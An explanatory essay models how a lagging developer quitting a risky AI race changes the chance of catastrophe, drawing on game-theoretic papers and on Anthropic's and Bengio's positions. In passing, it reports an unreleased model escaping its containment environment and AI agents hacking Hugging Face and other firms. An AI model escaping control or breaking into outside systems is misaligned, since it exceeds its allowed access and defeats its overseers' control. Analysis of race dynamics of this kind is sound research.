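# The value of a trailing developer dropping out of a risky technology race

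## Leaving a technology race, and where its danger comes from

A risky technology race is a competition to be first to build something powerful that could also cause a disaster for everyone. The contestants may be companies, states or research teams, and the technology may be a weapon, an engineered pathogen or an advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Economists have modelled patent races since the late 1970s, but a firm that fails in a patent race loses at most what it has spent. In a risky technology race, one developer's failure can also ruin its rivals and people who never took part. So when a developer has fallen behind and will probably lose, its decision to carry on or quit matters to more people than its shareholders.

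Developers stay in the race because the prize is large. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) treats the race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do, as nearly winner-takes-all, with the first to get there gaining military and economic dominance and the second getting almost nothing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a less lopsided contest, in which companies compete for commercial leadership and customers can still switch to a later product. In its worked scenario, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5, but the rival can still win.

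Safety work slows a developer down. An AI company has a limited number of chips, and those running safety research cannot train a stronger model at the same time. Caution also takes time. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to wait for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that ignition was improbable, but the worry lasted until after the first test. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, attribute the decision to proceed partly to American uncertainty about how far Germany had got with its own bomb.

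### Leaders, laggards and exits

The leader is the developer with the most advanced technology. A trailing developer, or laggard, has less advanced technology and so a smaller chance of winning. That chance is seldom zero, because research involves luck and a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first.

Exit means permanently ending work towards the prize. It is easily confused with slowing down, pausing or narrowing efforts. A developer that slows down is still in the race. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the whole field to slow down so that safety research could catch up. A developer that pauses stops for a while and keeps the option of resuming. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI halted its most advanced training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment built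 to contain it. A developer that narrows its efforts also stays in the race. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) described Amazon dropping most of a product line to concentrate on a single new frontier model, which might make it a stronger contestant.

A firm exits a technology race only if it stops permanently, because otherwise its rival has to plan for it to restart. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm picks a speed between zero and one at every moment, and a firm at zero can start again whenever it likes. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can never restart, so the other firm can treat its technology as frozen.

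Merging with a rival and assisting one differ from exit in what happens to the laggard's resources. A merger reduces the number of contestants by one, as an exit does, but the people and machines stay in the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) recommended mergers as the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. Assisting a rival means handing over staff, chips or research findings, which may make the rival faster, safer or both. A laggard can quit and then assist a rival, but these are separate decisions with separate effects.

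A developer that leaves the race must also decide what to do with the systems it has already built. Gan separates the danger of keeping a model of a given ability in use, which accumulates each month, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A company that stops development but keeps selling its existing model ends only the danger from training. South Africa went further by giving up both its nuclear weapons programme and its existing weapons, which it dismantled in 1990 and 1991.

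### Three assumptions about the source of danger

How much an exit helps depends above all on which systems can cause the disaster.

Winner-only risk is the assumption that only the winning developer's system can cause a disaster. Teller's fear fits this assumption, since only a team that finished a bomb and set it off could have ignited the atmosphere. Armstrong and his co-authors also assume winner-only risk, and they make it true partly by definition, because they count a careless team as the winner if it produces a disastrous AI before anyone else has a working one. The assumption leaves out disasters caused by failed prototypes and laboratory leaks.

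Every-contestant risk is the assumption that each developer adds its own chance of disaster while it races, whether or not it wins. In 1979, for example, anthrax escaped from a Soviet biological weapons laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed people, though nobody had won an arms race. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that European regulators were preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents (programs that act on their own) that had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms. These break-ins were nowhere near a catastrophe, but they show that systems from more than one contestant can do harm outside the laboratory while the race is still undecided. In Gan's model of this assumption, each company adds to a common total of danger, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys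 what all of them have at stake.

Frontier risk is the assumption that the chance of disaster at any moment depends only on the most advanced system in existence. If two crews dig side by side towards an underground lake at an unknown depth, only the deeper crew can break through. Fudenberg and Koh assume this in both papers. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from advancing, as if some unknown level of technology would trigger disaster, so a follower that reaches a level the leader has already passed adds no danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger comes from the leader's technology being ahead of what safety research can handle, and it persists during a pause until safety catches up.

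Frontier risk is the most demanding of these assumptions. It requires the leader's survival at a given level to be good evidence that the level is safe for others, which is plausible if all developers build similar things in similar ways. A follower with different methods or sloppier containment could have an accident at a level the leader passed safely. Real races may also mix the structures. Emery-Xu and his co-authors start from winner-only risk but later let the loser's tests add to the danger.

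### Hazard and enmity

When danger builds up over time, a hazard rate is easier to work with than a single probability of disaster. The hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, such as 1 percent a month, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative hazard is the hazard rate added up over a period, so 1 percent a month for a year gives 0.12.

That total is a cumulative hazard rather than a probability. The chance of a disaster within the year is slightly below 12 percent, because each month's 1 percent applies only if the world has survived the previous months. The chance of surviving a cumulative hazard of H is exactly exp(-H), a relation that IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives for the failure of machines. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 - exp(-H), or about 11 percent when H is 0.12. The two figures nearly agree for small totals but diverge as the danger grows. In Gan's main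 scenario, a cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Cumulative hazard is useful because contributions from different developers or months can be added together, while probabilities cannot.

Enmity, written E, measures how bad a rival's safe victory is for a developer. Armstrong and his co-authors assign a value of 1 to the developer's own safe success, 1 - E to a rival's safe success, and 0 to a disaster. At E = 0 the developer does not mind who succeeds safely, and at E = 1 it regards losing as no better than disaster. If E = 0.3, a rival's safe victory is worth 0.7, so the developer would be indifferent between conceding to a perfectly safe rival and winning itself with a 30 percent chance of catastrophe.

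Enmity here means what Emery-Xu and his co-authors describe as the opportunity cost of losing. It doesn't require hatred, since a company with friendly feelings towards its competitors may still lose nearly everything if one of them wins. Enmity affects how much danger a developer will accept in order to win and how much it gives up by leaving, but it has no direct effect on whether a given system fails.

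### What an exit changes

When a trailing developer drops out, the chance of disaster can change for four reasons. The developer no longer creates any risk itself, and its chance of winning passes to the remaining developers. They may also behave differently, and the race may become longer or shorter.

The most obvious effect of a laggard's exit is to remove the laggard's own risk, and this effect depends more than any other on the source of danger. Under every-contestant risk, the reduction is the hazard the laggard would have added over the rest of the race, minus whatever its existing systems go on adding. Under winner-only risk, there is a reduction only if the laggard would have come from behind and won. Under frontier risk, the reduction is zero for as long as the laggard would have stayed behind.

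The value of a laggard dropping out also depends on how careless laggards are. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in a laboratory game were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which offered them a way to catch up. In the theoretical model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, however, a weak laggard, or one whose rivalry with the leader is only moderately hostile, refrains from using a risky technology while it is behind. The two results are compatible because the first concerns risks taken in developing the technology and the second concerns the decision to use it, so a laggard could cut corners in development and still never deploy the technology.

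When a laggard drops out, its chance of winning passes to the remaining developers. The world gains if they are more careful than the laggard and loses if they are less careful. When the risk comes only from the winner, the exit removes the danger of the laggard winning but adds some danger because a rival is more likely to win.

How the leader will behave is harder to predict. With one fewer rival, it may feel able to take more care, or it may change little if it was mainly worried about the runner-up. It can respond only if it knows about the exit and believes it is real. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

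A race with fewer contestants may take longer to produce a winner, although it may end sooner if the quitter's engineers and chips go to the leader. In Gan's model, a longer race can be safer or more dangerous, because it increases exposure to systems that are already dangerous but also gives safety research more time to accumulate. A year of safety research at the effort Gan assumes cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only increase the danger.

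These four changes interact, so how much of the benefit is credited to each can depend on the order in which they are counted. If the race runs longer, for example, the extra months matter more when the remaining developers are careless than when they are careful. Gan's figures show how large this effect can be in a related problem, where the extra danger of racing, compared with a jointly chosen pace, is divided between two causes: the contest for the prize, and each company counting only its own share of the danger its speed adds. Removing the contest accounts for about 91 percent of the extra danger if it is done first, but about 39 percent if it is done second. The total effect of an exit does not depend on the order, and the total determines whether the world is safer.

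In an example race with three developers, if all of them stay in, A (the leader) has a 60 percent chance of winning, B (the runner-up) has 30 percent, and C (the laggard that might quit) has 10 percent. These percentages describe only who is likely to finish first, so C could be the most careful of the three or the most reckless.

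## If only the winner's system is dangerous, an exit changes who wins

Under winner-only risk, a laggard's exit changes only who wins, as long as the other developers carry on exactly as before. The effect on the chance of disaster then depends on each developer's chance of winning, p, and the chance, f, that its system fails disastrously if it wins. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, as restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each competitor picks a safety level between 0 and 1, and the winner's level is the chance of avoiding disaster, so a developer's f is 1 minus its safety level. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how people and AI language models play a simulated race, uses a similar rule. In every round a company takes either a safe step of 1 unit or an unsafe step of 1.5 units, and each unsafe step adds to its risk of a setback. Only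 the company in front at the end faces that risk, and the setback is its private loss rather than a disaster for everyone.

### Deriving the effect of an exit

The total risk R is each developer's chance of winning multiplied by its chance of failing, added up over all developers:

R = sum of p_i f_i

Someone always wins in this model, so the chances of winning add up to 1, and R is the average of the f's weighted by each developer's chance of winning. In the example race, A, B and C have 60, 30 and 10 percent chances of winning. If their systems would have 10, 20 and 50 percent chances of failing, R is 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.05, or 17 percent.

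Now let a developer k leave. Its own contribution, p_k f_k, disappears. The remaining chances add up to only 1 - p_k, and if k's chance passes to the others in proportion to what they already had, each of them grows by a factor of 1/(1 - p_k). The new risk is

R' = (R - p_k f_k)/(1 - p_k)

and subtracting the old risk gives the change:

R' - R = p_k(R - f_k)/(1 - p_k)

The sign depends only on R - f_k. An exit reduces the risk only if the quitter is more dangerous than the average winner.

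When C leaves, A's chance of winning rises to 66.7 percent and B's to 33.3 percent, and the risk falls from 17 to 13.3 percent. If C is instead the safest of the three, with an f of 5 percent, the risk is 12.5 percent with C in the race and rises to 13.3 percent when C leaves.

The more realistic version depends on why the laggard is behind. Participants in the experiment on falling behind took more unsafe steps when they were losing, and a developer that reacted the same way would have a high f. But a developer may also be behind because it has spent its time and chips on safety, in which case its f could be the lowest in the field.

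The change can also be written as p_k(g - f_k), where g is the average f of the developers that win in k's place. A developer with very little chance of winning therefore changes the total risk very little by leaving. With a 10 percent chance of winning, C can change the total risk by at most 10 percentage points, and would change it by that much only if a perfectly safe system replaced one certain to fail, or the reverse. If C's chance were 1 percent and its f still 50 percent, its exit would cut the risk by less than 0.4 points. A could cut the risk by 0.6 points by lowering its own f from 10 to 9 percent.

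### Who inherits the laggard's chance

The proportional rule is exact if each developer has a constant chance of making the breakthrough in any given month, independently of the others. It is inaccurate when some developers share a method. If A uses one method while B and C both use another, C would win mainly if the second method turned out better. If C dropped out, B would win in most of those cases.

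The table gives the total risk in percent for three values of C's f, with A's f held at 10 percent and B's at 20 percent.

| C's f | C stays | C's chance goes to A | Split in proportion | C's chance goes to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.0 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| 15 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 14.0 |

If C is very dangerous or very safe, it hardly matters which rival inherits its chance of winning. It does matter if C's risk falls between A's and B's. At an f of 15 percent, for example, C's exit makes the world safer if A benefits and more dangerous if B does. A laggard in that position would want to know which rival will hire its engineers. OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to success makes sense for the same reason, since it specifies the kind of rival that should benefit.

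### Anthropic's case for staying in

The case of the safer laggard is also an argument for racing. A developer that considers the technology dangerous but trusts itself more than its rivals can conclude that leaving would make things worse. Anthropic has set out this position at length. Anthropic isn't trailing today, but the formula applies to a developer in any position, and the effect of leaving is larger for a developer with a good chance of winning. In the first version of the example, where A is both the leader and the safest, A's exit would raise the risk from 17 to 27.5 percent.

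Anthropic's original argument was about research. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company said that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability and that some safety methods work only on large models. It concluded that safety researchers need an institution that builds such models and puts safety first. Anthropic acknowledged that this creates a difficult trade-off, because safety research could speed up the release of dangerous systems.

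Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, makes a second argument, about rivals. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Under the stricter first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of danger, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company now says it cannot commit on its own to what it recommends for the whole industry.

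In the most recent statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company, because other companies can adopt its published safety methods and feel pressure to match its practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His version therefore depends more on how Anthropic affects other companies' f than on its chance of winning.

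If the case for staying rests on who wins, the developer needs a real chance of winning and an f well below the others' average. How far below average its f could be depends on how hard the safety problem is. In 2023 Anthropic described three possibilities, without attaching numbers to them: existing safety techniques are largely sufficient, catastrophe is plausible but a large effort can prevent it, or the problem is essentially unsolvable. In the purely illustrative figures below, the careful developer has a 30 percent chance of winning.

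| How hard safety is | Careful developer's f | Others' average f | Total risk if it stays | Total risk if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 2% | 1.7% | 2% |
| Hard but solvable | 10% | 40% | 31% | 40% |
| Essentially unsolvable | 90% | 95% | 93.5% | 95% |

Staying is worth 9 percentage points in the middle row and very little in the others, because almost anyone can be trusted to win if safety is easy, and caution barely helps if it is unsolvable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reaches much the same view without the arithmetic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He thinks Anthropic looks great to someone who believes the problems are difficult but within reach of its approaches, and that if they are much harder than that, the outlook is grim whoever is building. He adds that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

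That distinction matters because the formula only compares staying with leaving while everyone else races on, and leaves out the outcome in which nobody wins. In the bottom row, the careful developer's staying improves the world's chances by 1.5 points, but stopping the whole race would improve them far more. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 staff at the leading companies called on the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole field, and said that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

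Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. So the company's case depends on a judgement about which row of the table describes the world. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic judgement more than he argues for it.

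### Who judges which developer is safer

Even in the middle row, the argument works only for a developer that is safer than average, and developers are poorly placed to judge whether they are. R is an average of every developer's f, so not every f can be below it. If three companies stay in the race because each believes it is safer than the average winner, at least one of them is wrong, and that company's exit would not make the world more dangerous.

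Outside checks help with Anthropic's side of the comparison. The company publishes reports on the risks of its own models and has promised to let external reviewers examine them, which gives outsiders some evidence about its f. Anthropic knows much less about its competitors. Some commitments in its policy depend on how safe rivals are, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether those commitments apply and will have to use its best judgement.

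Those commitments also don't cover the case that matters most to the argument for staying, in which a careless competitor is close behind. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it promises to delay its most capable models until it can make a strong case for their safety. If all its close competitors can make such a case, it promises to match their protections, and to delay if necessary. In the case they leave out, a safe winner would be worth most to the world, but a developer is also under the most pressure to let its own f rise. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

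Sacrifices are better evidence of a low f than policies are, because a careless company has less reason to make them. Constantin's *"I take responsibility"* (2026) reports that Amodei defended Anthropic's record by saying the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. Such decisions are stronger evidence that a developer will make sacrifices for caution than that its system will be safe, since it could still fail to solve the technical problem.

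The developer's f at the finish also matters, and it may be higher than its f today. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of a rival gaining a decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible developers to cut corners. Anthropic faces that pressure. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company describes a business plan in its share-sale documents that depends on AI improving AI, and claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The pseudonymous author CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic intends to race to the most capable AI it can control and then spend its lead on safety research. Amodei describes the strategy differently, but CA23's objection that the lead has to be long enough to use applies to any developer that plans to be careful at the end. CA23 expects Anthropic's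 lead to be under a month.

### Bengio's case for leaving

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to staff at the leading companies, Bengio (2026) rejects the whole argument for staying. Yoshua Bengio is one of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible. He grants that the staff have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks safety work inside the companies does too little to slow the race, and sometimes gives way to the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He notes that each American company claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally. He thinks that neither the United States nor China, nor any of the companies, is ready to build AI safely.

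Some people inside the industry share part of that judgement. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes no company has solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep building at full speed for much longer. His view applies to every developer's f, including OpenAI's.

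If every developer's system had a 60 percent chance of failing, the total risk would be 60 percent whoever quit, so a high f for everyone does not by itself mean that a developer makes the world safer by leaving. Bengio's conclusion follows from the formula alone only if the company that leaves is more dangerous than the average winner, and he does not argue that about any particular company. His premise still weakens Anthropic's case, because if no company is close to ready, the differences between them may be too small to justify taking part.

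Bengio's request also differs from an exit because a company whose employees leave stays in the race, with a different p and f. Losing engineers may lower its chance of winning, and losing safety researchers may make its system more dangerous. Suppose B's safety staff leave and its f rises from 20 to 25 percent. Because B has a 30 percent chance of winning, the total risk in the first example rises by 1.5 points, from 17 to 18.5 percent. If the same researchers then found methods elsewhere that cut every developer's f by a tenth, the total risk would fall to about 16.7 percent, slightly below the original 17.

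Bengio would like staff who leave to join LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. He writes that Canada and Germany have committed more than 200 million dollars to its work. As its founder, he has an interest in persuading people to move, much as Anthropic has an interest in persuading them to stay. But research done outside the race could also make the eventual winner's system safer, whoever wins, and the formula leaves out this effect. The companies would have to adopt that research, though, which would be harder if the staff most likely to insist on it had left.

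### Pressure on rivals and influence on standards

The formula holds everyone's behaviour fixed, but both sides of this dispute believe that a developer's presence changes how its rivals behave. Let g be the rivals' average f while developer k is in the race, and g' their average after it has left. The change in risk becomes

p_k(g - f_k) + (g' - g)

The first part is the change in who wins, which is small when p_k is small. The second part can be large even then, because a developer with almost no chance of winning could still do a great deal of good or harm through its effect on others.

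In the earlier example, the exit of the safe version of C raised the risk from 12.5 to 13.3 percent. If C's presence had been pushing A and B to hurry, and each became one percentage point safer after it left, the risk would fall to 12.3 percent, so the exit would reduce the risk overall. If C had instead been setting a good example, and each became one point more dangerous without it, the risk would rise to 14.3 percent. In both cases, the one-point change in the rivals' risk has a larger effect than replacing C with a more dangerous winner, which adds only 0.8 points.

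There is some evidence that Anthropic sets an example. It published the first safety framework of its kind, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. These frameworks were also a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Even CA23, who considers the company's strategy deeply flawed, accepts that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. However, adopting a framework does not necessarily lower f, and nobody has measured how much safer any company's systems became as a result.

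The evidence of added pressure is also indirect. Amodei concedes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also accelerates the field. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier, then released models that did. In Gan's model, which assumes that every contestant's system poses a risk, each additional company makes all the others race harder. If one company slows down but stays in the race, it achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals still gain just as much from speeding up. That result supports Anthropic's reluctance to slow down alone, but it does not apply to a company that leaves, because an exit also reduces the number of contestants.

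*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that safety research requires access to the most advanced systems. If racing brings each new level of ability sooner, researchers will have made less progress on safety by the time it arrives. A company that joins the race to do safety research could therefore reduce the total safety progress made by each level, unless its own discoveries make up for the lost time.

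An exit would also affect the two influences differently. If Anthropic left tomorrow, the laws that grew out of its framework would remain in force, and rivals could keep using its published methods. The world would lose only the influence Anthropic has yet to exert, so its past record overstates the loss. Its pressure on rivals would end more quickly, although the models it had already released would still set a standard for them to beat.

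## How a rival's exit changes the leader's caution

A developer with no chance of winning can still make a race more dangerous if the leader hurries to stay ahead of it. Armstrong and colleagues modeled the size of this effect in a 2016 paper in *AI and Society*.

Each team in the model has a capability, c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. Its score is c - s, where s is its safety level from 0 to 1, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 - s.

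Armstrong and colleagues measure safety and capability in the same units, so lowering safety from 0.6 to 0.5 helps a team as much as 0.1 more capability would. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, called the capability range, with every value equally likely. If the range is small, the teams have similar abilities and the one that takes the most risk wins. If it is large, the most capable team usually wins and lowering safety helps little.

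Every team chooses the safety level that serves it best given what the others choose, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The choice depends on whether the teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's.

### The runner-up sets the leader's safety

Suppose that three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2, that everyone knows these figures, and that enmity is 1, meaning each team considers losing as bad as a disaster. The runner-up can score at most 0.7, by abandoning every precaution. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which matches that score, because the runner-up could overtake it if it were any more careful. The resulting risk of disaster is 70 percent. The third team can score at most 0.2, too little to threaten the leader.

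At lower enmity, the runner-up is less desperate. Let D be the gap in capability between the leader and the runner-up, and let s be the leader's safety. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just under s - D, which is then its chance of a safe victory. If it concedes instead, the leader succeeds safely with probability s, and the runner-up values that success at 1 - E. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if

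s - D > (1 - E)s

which simplifies to s > D/E. The leader can raise its safety as far as D/E without provoking a challenge, and it can be completely safe if the gap is at least as large as the enmity. In the example, the gap is 0.3, so halving enmity to 0.5 would double the leader's safety to 0.6.

The table shows what happens to the risk when one of the three teams quits and the others know it.

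| Who quits | Gap between the top two | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| Third team | 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| Runner-up | 0.8 | 20% | 0% |
| Leader | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

If the runner-up quits, the leader's closest rival is the third team, at 0.2, and the leader can be much more cautious. If the third team quits instead, the leader still has to stay ahead of the runner-up, so it behaves exactly as before. Any safety level low enough to keep the runner-up from overtaking the leader also keeps every weaker team from doing so, so adding a dozen more teams at 0.2 wouldn't change the leader's behavior either.

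When capabilities are known, the most capable team always wins, so a laggard's exit doesn't change who wins. It can affect the risk only by changing how the leader behaves, and only the runner-up's exit can do that.

Even the runner-up's exit may achieve little if another team is close behind it. The exit raises the leader's safety by the gap between the runner-up and the third team, divided by enmity, until the leader is completely safe. If the third team were at 0.65 instead of 0.2, the runner-up's exit would cut the risk only from 70 to 65 percent. Several close followers would all have to leave to make the leader much safer. If the leader is already far enough ahead to be completely safe, no exit can reduce the risk further.

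The third team's exit can change the risk if its engineers and chips go to a rival. If they raise the runner-up from 0.7 to 0.75, the leader's advantage shrinks and the risk rises to 75 percent. If they raise the leader to 1.05, the risk falls to 65 percent. Even a team with no chance of winning therefore has a reason to care who hires its staff.

The effect of an exit also depends on what the leader believes about its rivals. If it wrongly believes the third team's capability is 0.8, it will lower its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the third team's exit would let it return to 0.3. The Americans similarly overestimated Germany's atomic bomb programme, so if they had believed that Germany had withdrawn, they might have lost much of their reason to hurry. But if the true runner-up quits and the leader doesn't find out, the leader stays at 0.3 and the risk remains 70 percent.

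The third team is completely irrelevant because the highest score always wins. It would matter more in races where luck sometimes lets a weak contestant win. The model also allows for trailing teams that cut corners. At enmity 1, the runner-up gives up all its safety, which is an extreme form of what lagging participants did in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. But because only the winner creates risk in the model, this endangers nobody unless the runner-up wins.

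### Having fewer teams from the start

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate how the average risk depends on the number of teams. These results don't show what happens when a laggard quits, because they compare races that had different numbers of teams from the beginning, such as three and two, before anyone knows which team will turn out to be strong.

When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A slight cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut does harm only if the team wins, which is less likely in a larger field, so the expected harm from a team's own risk-taking falls as the number of teams rises. The equilibrium safety level is the capability range divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to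 a maximum of 1. At a range of 1 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 2/3 with three teams and 1/2 with two.

The table gives the average risk, in percent, for different numbers of teams.

| Teams | Nobody's capability known (range 1, enmity 1) | Everyone's capability known (range 1, enmity 1) | Only own capability known (range 4, enmity 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 3.1 |
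| 4 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 4.0 |

When every team's capability is known, races with two teams are safer on average than races with three, although the exit of the third-placed team has no effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* attributes the difference to the top two capabilities being close together more often when there are more teams.

A race between two teams is safer on average than a race between three only because the missing team may be the runner-up. When three teams' capabilities are drawn between 0 and 1, adjacent teams are on average a quarter apart, so the leader's safety averages 0.25 and the risk is 75 percent. Removing the weakest team doesn't change the leader's gap, and removing the leader leaves two teams that are also a quarter apart on average, so the risk stays at 75 percent in both cases. Removing the runner-up doubles the average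 gap and lowers the risk to 50 percent. If each team is equally likely to be removed, the risk averages 66.7 percent, the same as in a race that starts with two teams.

### Why fewer teams can be more dangerous

When each team knows only its own capability, having fewer teams can increase the risk. At a capability range of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from five teams to two raises the average risk from about 4.0 to 4.7 percent. At a range of 1 and the same enmity, the same change lowers the risk from 72 to 56 percent, so having fewer teams increases the risk only when capability matters a great deal.

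A team in this version is completely safe if its capability is at least En - E + 1, where E is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. Below that level, its safety falls in proportion to its capability. At an enmity of 0.5, the threshold is 3 with five teams and 1.5 with two, so a team with a capability of 1.2 would choose a safety level of 0.4 against four rivals and 0.8 against one. Having fewer rivals therefore makes a team more careful or leaves its safety unchanged.

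But fewer teams also make a weak winner more likely, which is how Armstrong and colleagues explain the reversal. The best of two teams has a capability below 1.5 about 14 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for the best of five. Weak winners are more dangerous because strong teams feel secure enough to take every precaution.

These two effects change the risk of disaster in opposite directions. With five teams, the winner takes some risk in 24 percent of races, because the threshold for complete safety is higher, but causes a disaster in only one in six of those races. With two teams, the winner takes some risk in 14 percent of races and causes a disaster in one in three of them. Multiplying these figures gives the overall disaster risk of 4.0 percent with five teams and 4.7 percent with two. The risk is lower with three or four teams than with either two or five.

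The result can also reverse when every team knows everyone's capability. At the same range and enmity, going from five teams to two then cuts the risk from 26.5 to 12 percent, because the leader worries about its closest rival, which is usually further behind when there are fewer teams.

This does not justify keeping a known laggard in the race. A laggard was going to lose anyway, so its exit leaves the winner's capability unchanged, whereas starting with fewer teams removes a typical team that might have turned out to be the strongest and safest. If everyone already knows which team is weakest and how capable it is, the others have no reason to fear it, so its exit has no effect.

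If the teams didn't know who was weakest before the exit, its effect depends on what they learn from it. Suppose the weakest of five teams quits, again at a range of 4 and an enmity of 0.5. If the other four learn only that they have one fewer rival, each follows the rule for a four-team race. The same team wins as before but takes more care, and the average risk falls from 4.0 to 1.6 percent.

If the four remaining teams also learn the quitter's capability, and that all of them are above it, the exit raises the risk. A team only slightly better than the quitter now knows that it is probably behind the other three. It cuts its safety almost to zero, and stronger teams cut theirs in response. Solving the model again for these four teams gives an average risk of about 8.9 percent, more than twice the risk before the exit. Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that teams tend to take more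 risks when they know more about capabilities. A trailing team might therefore do more good by leaving without publishing how far it had got.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that a field with more firms is more dangerous. In its model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the first artificial general intelligence is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

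Because the pool is fixed in that model, going from three firms to two gives the third firm's resources to the other two. That is closer to a merger than to an exit in which the laggard's chips leave the industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on risk changes sign at a critical market size. Above that size, firms keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. So a laggard that gives its resources to its rivals will probably speed up the race, but whether it makes the race safer depends on how many firms are competing.

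### Strong and weak bidders in an all-pay auction

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins the prize, but every bidder pays its bid. Economists use this model for lobbying, where a politician keeps the losers' campaign contributions, and for research races, where the losers don't get their spending back. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) points out that a higher valuation of the prize can also represent greater ability, because a contestant that finds effort easier behaves like one that values the prize more.

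Suppose that three bidders value the prize at 100, 50 and 45, and that everyone knows these figures. Neither of the two strongest can settle on a predictable amount, because the other would either bid slightly more or give up, so both choose their bids at random. The strongest is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 50. The second bids nothing half the time and otherwise spreads its bids over the same range. The third always bids zero, because any positive bid would exceed its expected winnings.

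Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, give a formula for the expected total of the bids. If v1 and v2 are the two highest valuations, the total is

(v1 + v2)v2/(2v1)

or 37.5 in the example. Excluding the third bidder leaves the total at 37.5, because that bidder wasn't bidding anyway. Excluding the second lowers the total to about 32.6. But excluding the strongest raises it to about 42.8, because the remaining two, at 50 and 45, are closely matched and compete harder. This is the exclusion principle of Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*. A politician who wants large contributions may do best to turn away the lobbyist who values the favour most.

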